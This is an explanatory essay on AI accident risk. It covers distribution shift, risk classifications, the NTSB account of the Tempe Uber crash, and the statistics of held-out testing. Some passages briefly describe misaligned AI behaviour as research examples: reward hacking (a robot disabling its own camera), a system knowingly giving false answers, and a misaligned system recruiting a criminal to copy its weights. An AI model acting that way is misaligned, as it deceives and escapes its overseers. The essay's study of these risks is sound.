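# Accident risk in machine learning and the role of distribution shift

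## Accidents, misuse and the gap between training and deployment

An AI accident is harm that an artificial intelligence (AI) system causes without its developer or operator intending it. The developer builds and trains the system and the operator runs it, though one company may do both. An important cause of accidents in systems that learn from data is distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in which the developer trained and tested the system and those in which it later works.

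### Training, testing and deployment

In machine learning, a training procedure derives the rules a computer follows from examples supplied by an engineer, whereas in ordinary programming the engineer writes the rules. Most current systems rely on deep learning, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains in plain terms. A deep learning model consists of layers of small processing units, and the connections between them have adjustable strengths, called weights. The training procedure runs an example through the layers, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and changes the weights to reduce the error. After many repetitions, the model does well on the examples. In an image model, the early layers may come to detect edges and the deeper ones faces, but no engineer chooses these features, which emerge from the training procedure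 and whatever data the developer supplied.

A model can do well on its training examples by memorising them, so developers set some of the data aside before training and score the finished model on this held-out part. A high score is evidence of generalisation, which means that the learned behaviour carries over to cases outside the training set. But the held-out cases come from the same source as the training cases. If a developer collects ten thousand photographs of factory floors and reserves a thousand for the test, the score measures how well the model handles new photographs of factory floors, not how well it handles photographs of offices.

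A distribution is a range of situations together with the frequency of each. The developer draws both the training and the test data from the training distribution, written p0. The system's inputs in use come from the deployment distribution, p*. Distribution shift is any difference between the two. An input that is rare or absent under p0 is out-of-distribution.

How often each kind of input occurs matters as much as which kinds occur. For example, a cleaning robot might do its job properly on 99% of concrete floors and 60% of carpets (the figures are invented). If 95% of the floors in the training distribution p0 are concrete and the rest are carpeted, the robot passes its test with an average of about 97%. In a building where 95% of the floors are carpeted, the same robot's average falls to about 62%, even though it was trained on both kinds of floor.

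The notation p0 for the training distribution and p* for the deployment distribution comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), a paper by researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley that set much of the field's vocabulary. It points out that developers usually have plenty of labelled data (examples with the right answer attached) from p0 but little or none from p*, so they have no simple way to measure how well a system performs in deployment. The researchers also compare a trained model to software with an unwritten contract that promises good performance only if the two distributions are identical. They consider this condition hard to check and rarely met in practice.

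Ten years later, the problem also has a name in policy writing. Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" to mean that results on tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the world, partly because the tests leave out much of the complexity of real tasks. Distribution shift is a large part of this gap, but a test can also mislead by measuring the wrong thing.

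A system is robust if it continues to behave acceptably when conditions change or when somebody attacks it. These are two different properties. A model that reads traffic signs may fail on a stop sign in fog, which is a failure of robustness to shift. *Safety*, a textbook chapter on engineering software that contains machine learning, gives an example of a failure of robustness to attack, in which small stickers at carefully chosen spots on a stop sign lead a model to classify it as a speed limit sign. According to the chapter, the useful question about any claim of robustness is "Robust against what?"

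### Accident and misuse

Misuse is harm that someone using an AI system intends. The same physical events can be an accident or misuse. Suppose an electricity company runs its grid with an AI agent, a system that takes a series of actions with little human input between them. An operator tells the agent to send more power to one district. The line to that district needs maintenance, and it overloads and burns out, leaving the district without power. This is an accident if the operator wanted to supply the district and neither the operator nor the developer had any idea that the line would fail. If the operator knew about the line and wanted the blackout, it is misuse.

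The maintenance example is adapted from *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), in which Google DeepMind researchers sort the risks of advanced AI to choose countermeasures. They divide accidents, as the term is used here, into mistakes and misalignment. In a mistake, the system does not know that its outputs will lead to harm the developer did not intend; their example is the grid agent that lacked information about the line. In misalignment, the system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent, though the researchers admit that they use "knowingly" very broadly. They also include structural risks, which arise from interactions among many people, organisations or AI systems, and which nobody could have prevented just by changing one person's behaviour or one system's safety controls. A common example is competition that pushes every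 company to release early. Bengio and colleagues use broader categories of malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and most accidents would count as malfunctions.

Harm is an accident if the developer did not want it, even if they were to blame for skipping every test. Safety engineers similarly use "accident" for an undesired or unplanned event that causes harm. Amodei and colleagues define accidents as "unintended and harmful behavior" that can result when people design a real AI system badly, so their definition also includes a cause, poor design. Elsewhere in the paper, they describe an accident more loosely as a case where a designer had a certain task in mind, perhaps only informally, but the system built and deployed for that task produced harmful and unexpected results. The looser version fits distribution shift better, because a design that was adequate for p0 may turn out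 to be poor only once p* differs from it. Whether intent can cleanly classify every real case is disputed.

The term has older roots. In his epilogue to Vernor Vinge's novel *True Names*, Marvin Minsky (1984) warned that people who let machines choose the means expose themselves to "accidents and incidents" in which the machines misinterpret people's goals, perhaps without anyone realising until it is too late. He thought the slightest carelessness in designing very powerful machines would be enough to cause this. The phrase "AI accident" was in public use by 2012, when the University of Cambridge announced plans for a centre to study extinction-level risks. One of its founders, the philosopher Huw Price, recalled a remark by another, the software engineer Jaan Tallinn. In his pessimistic moments, Tallinn rated an AI accident as a likelier cause of his own death than heart disease or cancer.

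Accident risk was already paired with misuse by May 2016, when Karnofsky explained in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* why the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy would prioritise the subject. He discussed "accident risks" alongside "misuse risks". The causes of accidents he listed included goals that programmers had specified wrongly and, separately, the failure of AI systems to detect and respond to "major context changes", another term for distribution shift. *Concrete Problems* came out the following month. Karnofsky (2016), in a short note also titled *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, welcomed it as a paper on accident risk and disclosed that four of its authors were friends and technical advisors of Open Philanthropy, so the shared vocabulary is probably not a coincidence.

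### Three sources of accidents

Amodei and colleagues classify accidents by where the design process went wrong. They identify three such points and link five research problems to them, illustrating each problem with a fictional office-cleaning robot.

| Where the process went wrong | Research problem | What the cleaning robot might do |
|---|---|---|
| The objective is wrong | Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because the direct route is faster |
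| The objective is wrong | Reward hacking | Disable its own camera, so that it registers no mess |
| The objective is right but too costly to check often | Scalable oversight | Throw out a stray phone along with the sweet wrappers |
| The objective is right but the learning goes badly | Safe exploration | Try a new way of mopping and put a wet mop into a power socket |
| The objective is right but the learning goes badly | Distributional shift | Apply methods from the office on a factory floor, where they are dangerous |

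An objective here is the formal quantity that a system is trained to maximise. If the designer specifies the wrong one, the harm remains "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data". A robot rewarded for seeing no mess, for example, can earn the reward by not looking. Side effects also come from a badly specified objective. An objective that covers only one aspect of a large environment leaves the system indifferent to the rest, so a robot rewarded for moving a box across a room will probably knock over a vase in its path. The designer can add a penalty for breaking vases, but the robot could also short out sockets or damage walls, and nobody can list every such harm in advance.

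With the second source, the designer knows what is wanted, or can at least ask someone who does, but asking every time is impractical. The people in the office could tell the robot whether each object on the floor belongs to anybody, but a robot that asked about every object would be of little use to them. The robot therefore gets answers about a few objects and extrapolates to the rest, sometimes badly.

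In the third case the objective is correct, and the system would act correctly if its picture of the world were accurate. The picture is inaccurate because the training data were insufficient or badly chosen, or because the model is too simple to represent what matters. Harm can occur during learning, when the system tries actions whose consequences it cannot yet predict, which is the problem of safe exploration. It can also occur after learning, when the system acts under p* based on what it learned under p0, which is the problem of distribution shift.

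Distribution shift is one of several causes of accidents, and distinguishing them is useful because they have different remedies. More varied training data may well help the robot that has never encountered a factory. It won't fix the robot that covers up messes, and might make it better at covering them up in more kinds of building. An accident can also involve more than one of these faults. For example, a designer might forget to penalise breaking vases because the training building contained none, and the wrong objective would then be harmless until the robot moved to a building with vases.

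### Two demands on a system under shift

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" considers a cleaning robot moved between an office and a factory. Methods that work in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor. A robot from a factory may have found that harsh cleaning materials work well, but those materials could do a lot of harm in an office. If the office has pets and the robot has never encountered an animal, it might try to wash one with soap. The pet is plainly an out-of-distribution input. In the other cases, each object may look familiar even though the learned response is no longer appropriate.

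Developers cannot expect a system to work perfectly in every new setting, so Amodei and colleagues ask that it "perform reasonably" on p*, meaning that it often performs well there and knows when it is performing badly. Knowing here requires only a usable signal, such as a confidence score that drops when errors become more frequent. Ideally, the system responds to the signal by falling back on a cautious action or asking a human for help.

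A system can fail either demand without failing the other. A speech recogniser developed on clean recordings does very badly on noisy speech, and so fails the first demand. The paper reports first-hand observations that such a recogniser is often also highly confident in its wrong transcriptions, and so fails the second demand too. A system that fails the first demand but meets the second is much safer. A robot that stops at the door of an unfamiliar room and calls for its operator does no cleaning, but it also does no damage. A system may be able to meet the second demand even where the first is hopeless, because when the data look nothing like p0, it need only output a high estimate of its own error rate.

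A model that does not signal when it may be wrong does the most harm where other safeguards depend on that signal. Hospital staff may review only the automated diagnoses that the model marks as uncertain, so they never see a wrong diagnosis made with high confidence. A safety check may itself be a trained model, such as one that judges whether the route ahead of a vehicle is clear, and it can then fail without warning in the same new conditions as the system it guards. Even a model that signals its uncertainty may not be able to get useful help, because in an emergency there may be no time to ask, and with a complicated output it may not be clear what to ask.

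### The argument from shift to serious harm

Together, these points form a four-step argument that distribution shift is a source of serious accidents. All four steps must hold for such an accident to happen.

1. Conditions change. The system meets situations in use that were rare or absent in training, or meets familiar ones in very different proportions. This is the least controversial step, given how seldom p0 and p* coincide.

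2. The learned behaviour fails to carry over. This does not follow from the first step, since a model may cope with a great many changes. One of the paper's authors had found in speech recognition that training on several distributions at once helped a model on new ones.

3. Nobody notices in time. The model gives no sign of trouble, and neither its operators nor any automatic check catches the error before it takes effect. More autonomy makes this step likelier. A system that only makes recommendations leaves a person the chance to disregard them, whereas Bengio and colleagues warn that agents make it harder for people to intervene before a failure does harm.

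4. The harm is large. Most errors by most systems are cheap, and even a frequent error stays cheap if the surrounding system contains it, for instance with a guardrail outside the model that blocks unsafe actions. Amodei and colleagues were themselves careful at this point. They called small-scale accidents "a very concrete threat" once machine learning controls industrial processes or health systems, and they found the risk of larger ones more difficult to gauge. Karnofsky, who took global catastrophe from an accident seriously enough to direct grants at preventing it, did not think its overall likelihood was high, and thought the idea made sense only for certain kinds of AI.

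## How far intent sorts AI harms

A blackout on an electricity grid can be an accident or misuse, depending on what the operator wanted. Sorting harms by intent is useful because it indicates whose behaviour has to change. A government or company can try to deter someone who wants to cause harm, or keep the system out of their hands. Deterrence will do little when nobody wanted the harm, so the people who build and run the system have to change what they do.

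In *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), the political scientists Zwetsloot and Dafoe spelled out this reasoning. People who think in terms of misuse look for ways to change a malicious individual's motives, incentives or access. People who think in terms of accidents want an engineer to be more patient, competent or cautious, and favour systems that humans can interpret and that do not fail catastrophically in new circumstances. Both groups assume that harm would become much less likely if one person or organisation behaved differently. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue that this assumption often fails because it covers only the last step in a long chain of causes.

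### Structural risk

By "structure" they mean the environment and incentives in which people act. Structural risk would barely change if any one person acted differently. They compare it to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set the snow moving. Their historical example is the role of railways in the First World War, which involved neither malfunction nor misuse. On one prominent interpretation, which historians still debate, interlocking railway timetables forced European states to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped turn largely defensive decisions into a general war.

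AI could alter the structure in a similar way. Better data collection and processing might let one state track another's missiles and submarines. The other state might then fear that it could no longer retaliate after a first strike, which would give it a reason to escalate early in a crisis. This could happen without any AI system malfunctioning or taking part in the fighting. Zwetsloot and Dafoe leave open how plausible this is.

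Structure can also affect how people build and use AI, which bears more directly on accidents. Military planners may know that an autonomous weapon could fail and still adopt it because an adversary has one that reacts faster than any human. Telling them to be careful would not remove that pressure. The article's main civilian example is a fatal crash involving one of Uber's self-driving cars.

### The Tempe crash

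On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's self-driving unit struck and killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a wide road at a place with no pedestrian crossing. Uber was both the developer of the driving software and the operator of the car, which had a safety driver at the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes how the software classified the woman in the seconds before the crash.

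| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, and not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
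| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

The car was travelling at about 44 mph when its radar first detected the pedestrian, early enough to stop. But the software never classified her as a pedestrian, and it recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact.

The software predicted an object's path from its recent positions and a typical goal for its class, such as continuing along the lane for a vehicle in a traffic lane. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the earlier positions, and it treated unknown objects as stationary. It therefore repeatedly lost track of the woman's steady movement across the road. The software also never assigned pedestrians the goal of crossing the road away from a marked crossing. It could still have predicted such a crossing from a person's speed and direction,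 but only if it had consistently classified them as a pedestrian.

Three design decisions then prevented hard braking:

- Uber's test cars switched off Volvo's factory-fitted collision warning and automatic emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving. Both companies said that the two systems were incompatible, because their radars used the same frequencies and the brake module could not rank competing commands.
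- Uber's software suppressed braking for one second after it detected an emergency. This gave it time to check for a false alarm and gave the driver time to take over, but it did not alert the driver when the second began.
- If the hardest braking that Uber allowed could no longer prevent a collision, the software would not use it merely to make the collision less severe. It sounded an alert and began to slow down gradually.

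The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph. Volvo later simulated the crash with its own system switched on, assuming the sensors worked ideally. The simulated car avoided her in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

Uber's design relied on the safety driver to deal with emergencies. She was streaming a television show on her phone, and while the car was moving she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. She looked down about six seconds before impact, looked up with one second left, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car struck the woman. NTSB investigators estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and respond in time.

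Uber had few other protections. Its self-driving unit had no safety division, no formal safety plan and no dedicated safety manager. The head of operations also managed safety, but had no experience doing so. Each car had a camera pointing at the driver, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings. In autumn 2017, Uber had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one, which allowed it to run more cars. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as General Motors' affiliate Cruise, used two.

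### Several explanations of one crash

The crash was an accident in that neither Uber nor its driver wanted it, but the facts support several explanations for why it happened, each with its own remedy.

An engineer could call the crash a robustness failure, to be fixed with better software. The software kept changing its classification of a person walking beside a bicycle at night, away from a crossing, and the predictions it based on those classes were wrong. After the crash, Uber changed the program to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changed and to allow for people crossing anywhere. In Uber's own simulation, a version from September 2018 recognised the woman 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. The engineers already knew which case the software had to handle, which weakens this evidence. The failure was also not purely one of learned behaviour under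 distribution shift, since the software was designed to discard earlier positions and did not allow for people crossing the road away from a crossing.

The same facts also support a charge of negligence. Pedestrians crossing away from a marked crossing may have been outside what the software could handle, but the company knew about them. Its cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, its drivers regularly encountered jaywalkers, and it trained those drivers on a closed course with motorised dummies. The NTSB, which does not assign legal blame, found that the probable cause was the driver's failure to monitor the road and the software. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's inadequate risk assessment and supervision, Uber's failure to guard against complacency in people who monitor automated systems, the pedestrian's impairment by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of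 testing. On this view, the remedy is better management, and Uber later restored the second crew member, set up a safety department and installed cameras that alert a driver who looks away for several seconds.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe explain the crash by incentives. They write that engineers had turned off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive system would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars. The engineers also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering whether to cut the unit. The NTSB report, published nine months after the article, instead attributes the disabling of Volvo's system to radar interference and conflicting brake commands, and the one-second delay to false alarms. Commercial pressure could still have played a part, since a car that brakes for no reason makes a poor demonstration. But Zwetsloot and Dafoe also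 write that the car detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, which leaves out the 4.4 seconds in which the software had detected something without recognising a danger.

Other facts in the investigation support the structural explanation better. Uber could run more cars by cutting the crew, and Arizona did not require companies to submit a safety plan if they tested with a person in the car. When the NTSB published its findings, other developers could still test there as Uber had. But Cruise competed in the same industry and kept two people in its cars, so market pressure did not force Uber's decision.

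These explanations are compatible. An attentive driver would probably have prevented the death or made the impact less severe, and Volvo's braking system or better prediction software might have done the same. A state permit process might have required some of these protections in advance. Knowing that nobody intended the harm rules out deterring a malicious person as a remedy, but it does not help to choose among the other remedies.

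### Blame and the word "accident"

In a statement included in the NTSB's highway accident report, vice chairman Bruce Landsberg agreed with the findings but wrote that the crash "was not an accident". He reserved that word for events that nobody can foresee, and he considered this crash "predictable and avoidable".

Krueger (2023), an AI researcher, raised a similar objection to the word "accident" in discussions of AI in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe.) He thinks the word makes a harm sound unpredictable when it was an obvious risk that people did not take seriously enough. In his view, it absolves those who research, develop and deploy the technology, although they should have known better and some of them almost certainly did. He also worries that it leads people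 to think developers simply need to be more careful, when incentives push them to be less careful.

Several people replied that an event can be an accident even if someone is to blame for it. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, gave the example of a driver who closes his eyes for 20 seconds on a dare and accidentally drives into a shop. The word sounds natural there, though nobody would excuse the driver. He also mentioned the presidential commission on the accident at Three Mile Island, an American nuclear power station. The commission had "accident" in its name and assigned a great deal of blame. Byrnes finds the word useful because it makes clear that the people who switched the system on did not want the outcome. He finds that newcomers often assume the opposite when they hear about an AI catastrophe, even after he has corrected them many times.

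Rohin Shah, later the first author of Google DeepMind's paper on the risks of advanced AI, thought that calling something an accident tends to invite blame when it involves a company's released product. People describe the Boeing 737 MAX crashes as accidents, and they blame Boeing. He thought "structural" sounded more like a claim that no specific person or organisation was at fault. Krueger called this a good point but still thought structural risk was often the more accurate description.

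Rob Bensinger, another participant, defended the distinction as a natural one between bad outcomes that developers intended and those they did not. He disliked "accident" mainly because it sounds minor, like breaking a plate. When someone suggested "recklessness" instead, he replied that researchers who do not feel reckless in their daily work would think the warning did not apply to them.

On balance, engineering usage supports the replies. One participant noted that people in aviation speak of accidents even though everyone knows that aircraft sometimes crash. But Landsberg's statement shows that a senior safety official may understand "accident" as Krueger does, and another participant reported that road-safety specialists are moving away from the word. Writers can avoid this misunderstanding by defining an accident as unintended harm and stating separately who was to blame.

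Krueger asked Bensinger whether people intend only the outcomes they seek, or also those they know or could predict will follow from their actions. This question is harder to settle with a definition. Krueger held that a known side effect is not an accident. Suppose a company expects its product to injure some customers and sells it anyway, although it would prefer that nobody got hurt. The injuries are accidents if intent means wanting the harm, but not if it includes harm the company knowingly accepts.

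In *Misalignment and misuse*, Grace (2020) describes a future in which this kind of choice leads to catastrophe. A businessman called Bob can buy an AI system that plans business strategy. His company will thrive if he buys it and struggle otherwise. He suspects that AI will control everything within several hundred years if other firms keep buying such systems. He buys one anyway, much as companies use petrol vehicles even when people at those companies expect climate change to be a massive catastrophe. Eventually the AI systems devote all the resources in the universe to keeping many 21st-century businesses nominally successful.

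Grace argues that her scenario does not fit neatly under misuse, misalignment or accident. Bob made the choice knowingly, which resembles misuse. The outcome satisfies only the AI systems' values, which is misalignment. The legislators and manufacturers who left the decision to Bob may have made an error, and from their perspective the outcome was an accident. Bob's choice does not quite seem to be misuse, because he accepts the outcome without seeking it. The structural category fits better, since his refusal would change little if other owners went ahead. Grace considers this a natural way for things to go wrong in an economy, but her scenario is a thought experiment and is not evidence of how likely that is.

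### Newer ways of sorting risks

Recent classifications still use intent but add other criteria. Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind also consider what the AI system knew. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has a broad category for malfunctions. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), derives its categories from reports of real incidents. The last column of the table applies each set of definitions to the Tempe crash.

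| Scheme | Categories | Likely place of the Tempe crash |
|---|---|---|
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Misuse, accident, structural risk | Accident with structural causes |
| Shah and colleagues | Misuse, misalignment, mistakes, structural risks | Mistake, perhaps with structural causes |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Malicious use, malfunctions, systemic risks | Malfunction |
| Hoffmann | Intended: harm by design, misuse, attacks. Unintended: AI failures, oversight failures, integration harm | AI failure and failure of human oversight |

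Shah and colleagues group risks by the countermeasures needed. In misuse the adversary is the user, while in misalignment it is the AI system, for example one that gives convincing answers it knows to be false. A mistake involves no adversary, as when the grid agent unknowingly overloads a power line. The researchers use "knowing" broadly, to include a bias that the system has learned as a kind of instinct and cases where training has taught it to "honestly believe" that a harmful action is good.

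Under these definitions, distribution shift can lead to either a mistake or misalignment. A system makes a mistake if it fails to recognise an unfamiliar object, but it is misaligned if it copes well with a new setting and knowingly pursues a goal its developer did not want. Someone who sees only the harmful output may be unable to tell which has happened. The difference matters for research priorities because the paper excludes mistakes, on the ground that they seldom cause severe harm. It also excludes structural risks, because these often require new norms or institutions and are much harder for a developer to address.

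Shah and colleagues do not claim that their areas are separate or complete. For example, a misaligned system could recruit a criminal to help it copy its weights to another computer, which would combine misalignment with misuse. They expect countermeasures from both areas to still be useful in such a case.

The broader category of malfunctions can be applied without deciding what the system knew, but it fits less well when a system does harm while working as its developer planned. Hoffmann uses the term integration harm for the bad side effects of a functioning system in the setting where it is deployed. Starbucks, for instance, used an algorithm that scheduled staff according to predicted customer traffic. Employees' shifts changed constantly, often at short notice, and their weekly hours varied dramatically. There was no technical error, and the company probably did not want to cause hardship.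 More reliable traffic predictions would not have given the workers steadier hours.

Her other two unintentional mechanisms are AI failures and failures of human oversight. AI failures include errors, malfunctions, declining performance and biased output. Oversight fails when people working with a system do not catch or correct its errors. The three intentional mechanisms differ in who wants the harm. The developer wants it in harm by design, as with apps built to make sexual images of people without their consent. The user wants it in AI misuse, and an outsider who interferes with the system wants it in an attack.

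### What incident reports can measure

Hoffmann drew on the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit collection of reports on harm and near misses that had more than 1,200 entries by October 2025. For more than 200 of these incidents, CSET had already traced the events that led from a system's deployment to the harm. The six mechanisms came from recurring patterns in these events. Because those incidents were not a random sample and the database had since grown by more than half, Hoffmann then classified a random sample of 200 incidents to check whether the mechanisms still applied.

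AI failure was the most common mechanism, occurring in 89 of the 200 incidents (44.5%). Another 48 incidents (24%) were either harm by design or misuse, but the available information did not show which. One incident can involve several mechanisms, so the counts do not add up to 200. Most incidents came from unintentional mechanisms.

The 48 unresolved cases show a practical limit of sorting by intent. Somebody clearly wanted the harm, but outsiders usually cannot tell whether a user misused an ordinary model or a developer built one for the purpose. The remedy depends on which it was, because a rule for developers might prevent the second kind of case but do little about the first. Hoffmann describes intent as a spectrum that includes negligence and reckless disregard for foreseeable harm. In borderline cases, she assumes that harm was unintentional unless there is evidence otherwise. This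 working rule is reasonable, but it may classify some deliberate harm by design as integration harm.

The figure for AI failures supports the view that unintended errors are a common source of reported harm, but it does not show how many of those errors involve distribution shift. One case in the category is an Arkansas algorithm that allocated hours of home care to people with disabilities. It mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy, which led to wrong calculations for more than 19% of beneficiaries. Such errors can cause harm even if nothing about the people a program serves has changed.

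The percentages also don't estimate how often each kind of harm occurs. The database relies on press reports, so it overrepresents incidents that attract attention or fit a current debate. Hoffmann expects it to underrepresent less spectacular mechanisms such as integration harm. It will also miss failures that nobody notices, such as when a model gives confident wrong answers under new conditions and its operators accept them. Some harms, such as the effects of relying too heavily on AI in education, never appear as separate incidents. The count also gives every incident the same weight, whether it involves a death or a biased image.

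## Why good test results do not carry over to a changed deployment

Incident reports seldom include a failed system's pre-release test scores. Even a high score would not have ruled out the failure, because a test on held-out data bounds a model's error only under the training distribution p0. Under a different deployment distribution p*, the same model may make many more errors, or sometimes fewer.

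### What a held-out test guarantees

Suppose a classifier h receives an input x, such as an email, and outputs a label, such as "spam". Let y be the correct label. The expected error of h under p0 is the probability that it gets a new case from p0 wrong:

e0(h) = Pr[h(x) ≠ y], where (x, y) comes from p0

A developer cannot measure e0(h) exactly without checking every possible case. Instead, they count the errors on n held-out cases and divide by n, which gives the measured error ê0(h). Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, limits how far the measured error is likely to be from the true one. For any margin t,

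Pr[ |ê0(h) − e0(h)| ≥ t ] ≤ 2 exp(−2nt²)

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05, for 95% confidence, gives t = √(ln 40 / 2n). With 10,000 test cases, t is about 0.0136. If a model gets 1.0% of those cases wrong, the developer can be 95% confident that its true error rate under p0 is within about 1.4 percentage points of 1.0%.

The inequality holds for any classifier, from a simple formula to a neural network with billions of weights. It requires that the test cases are independent draws from p0 and that the developer chose the model before looking at the test results. Someone who tries a thousand models and keeps the one with the best test score cannot apply the inequality unchanged to that score. The draws are not independent if the system's actions change what it encounters next.

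Even when all these conditions hold, the guarantee covers only e0(h), not the deployment error e*(h). A test set of 10 million cases would shrink the margin to about 0.04 percentage points, but it would not reduce the difference between e0(h) and e*(h).

### A region that is rare in testing and common in use

An invented example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose a model is always wrong on inputs in some region R, such as photographs taken in fog, and wrong 1% of the time elsewhere.

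| | Share under p0 | Share under p* | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region R | 0.01% | 10% | 100% |
| Everywhere else | 99.99% | 90% | 1% |
| Overall error | 1.01% | 10.9% | |

As with the cleaning robot on concrete and carpet, the overall figure is an average weighted by how common each kind of input is. Under p0 it is 0.0001 × 1 + 0.9999 × 0.01, or about 1.0%. Under p* it is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.01, or 10.9%.

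A test set of 10,000 cases from p0 will contain one case from R on average, and has a 37% chance of containing none. If it does contain one, the model gets it wrong, but it also gets about 100 others wrong, and nothing marks this error as more important than the rest.

The overall score also barely distinguishes this model from a much safer one. A model that is wrong 1% of the time everywhere, including in R, has an error of 1.00% under p0, compared with 1.01% for this model. Hoeffding's inequality would require about 750 million test cases to guarantee that the two scores could be told apart, but a hundred photographs taken in fog would expose the difference. Those photographs are easy to collect, but only if somebody already suspects that R matters.

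### Three kinds of shift

The probability of a case is the probability of its input, p(x), times the probability of its label given that input, p(y|x). It also equals the probability of the label, p(y), times the probability of the input given that label, p(x|y). Researchers name types of shift by which of these probabilities change.

- Covariate shift means that p*(x) ≠ p0(x) but p*(y|x) = p0(y|x). The inputs change, while the correct answer for any given input stays the same.
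- Label shift means that p*(y) ≠ p0(y) but p*(x|y) = p0(x|y). The classes occur in new proportions, while the members of each class look the same as before.
- Concept shift means that p*(y|x) ≠ p0(y|x). The correct answer for the same input changes.

*A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of a spam filter that learns from one group's email and then serves a new user. If the new user receives different email but agrees with the group about what is spam, this is covariate shift. If the new user considers shop newsletters spam and the group did not, it is concept shift. Region R is a case of covariate shift, provided the correct labels have stayed the same.

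Label shift is common in medicine, because a disease can be much rarer in the general population than among patients at a specialist clinic. The table gives the results for 1,000 people in each setting, using a hypothetical diagnostic test with a sensitivity of 80% (it raises an alarm for 80% of people with the disease) and a specificity of 90% (it raises no alarm for 90% of people without it).

| | Clinic (20% have the disease) | Screening (2% have the disease) |
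|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 200 | 20 |
| True alarms | 160 | 16 |
| People without the disease | 800 | 980 |
| False alarms | 80 | 98 |
| Share of alarms that are true | 67% | 14% |
| Share of all results that are correct | 88% | 90% |

The test's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both settings, but a doctor who learned at the clinic to trust the alarms will be wrong to trust about six in seven of them during screening. Accuracy still rises slightly, because most people screened are healthy and the test is better at recognising healthy people. Accuracy can therefore be misleading when a disease is rare. Vandenburgh (2023) notes in *Machine Learning and Knowledge* that if 2% of patients have a disease, a model that rarely detects it will almost always be right, even if its output has little to do with the disease. A model that never raised an alarm would be 98% accurate.

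Label shift is relatively easy to correct if somebody knows the new proportions. An alarm multiplies the odds of disease by 8, because the alarm rate is 80% among the sick and 10% among the healthy. At the clinic, odds of 1 to 4 become 2 to 1, a 67% chance of disease. In screening, odds of 1 to 49 become 8 to 49, a 14% chance.

This calculation also shows that the categories overlap. The probability of disease given an alarm has fallen, so p(y|x) has changed, and this label shift also fits the definition of concept shift. Label shift still deserves a separate name because the whole change follows from one number, the prevalence of the disease. Real shifts can also mix the types. People who come for screening may be younger than clinic patients as well as healthier, and the disease may look different in younger people.

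### Reweighting the test cases

Developers often have plenty of unlabelled inputs from deployment, for instance in a system's logs, but few correct labels for them. Under covariate shift, they can in principle use these inputs to estimate the deployment error from the old test cases. Importance weighting multiplies the error on each test case by

w(x) = p*(x) / p0(x)

so that an input that is twice as common in deployment as in testing counts twice. The average of the weighted errors over p0 equals the average of the ordinary errors over p*, because multiplying p0(x) by w(x) gives p*(x).

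In the example, the weight is 0.1 / 0.0001 = 1,000 inside R and about 0.9 outside. The method gives the right answer on average over many test sets, but a developer has only one, and the estimate depends almost entirely on how many cases from R happen to be in that set.

| Cases from R among 10,000 | Chance of this | Estimated deployment error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 0.9% |
| 1 | 37% | 10.9% |
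| 2 | 18% | 20.9% |
| 3 | 6% | 30.9% |

These estimates assume that errors outside R occur at exactly the expected rate. The true value is 10.9%, but more than a third of the time the developer would get an estimate of 0.9%, which is even lower than the ordinary test score.

Statisticians measure this loss of precision with the effective sample size, which is n divided by the average of w² under p0. Here the average is about 100.8, so the 10,000 weighted cases carry roughly as much information as 99 equally weighted ones. Matching the precision of 10,000 equally weighted cases would take about a million cases from p0. The margin from Hoeffding's inequality grows in proportion to the range of the values being averaged. A weighted error can be anything from 0 to 1,000, so the margin rises from 0.0136 to 13.6, which is useless for an error rate that cannot exceed 1.

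The calculation also assumes that the developer knows the weights. In practice, the developer would have to estimate p0(x) and p*(x) from samples, and a single case from R gives a poor estimate of how rare R is. If R never occurs under p0, computing the weight would require dividing by zero, and no number of test cases would help.

Domain adaptation means learning from one distribution to make predictions on another. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, call the sample sizes that weighting requires "very unrealistic". A later paper, *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, finds that even under covariate shift, performance cannot be guaranteed without strong prior knowledge of the task or prohibitively large training samples.

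### An assumption that unlabelled data cannot test

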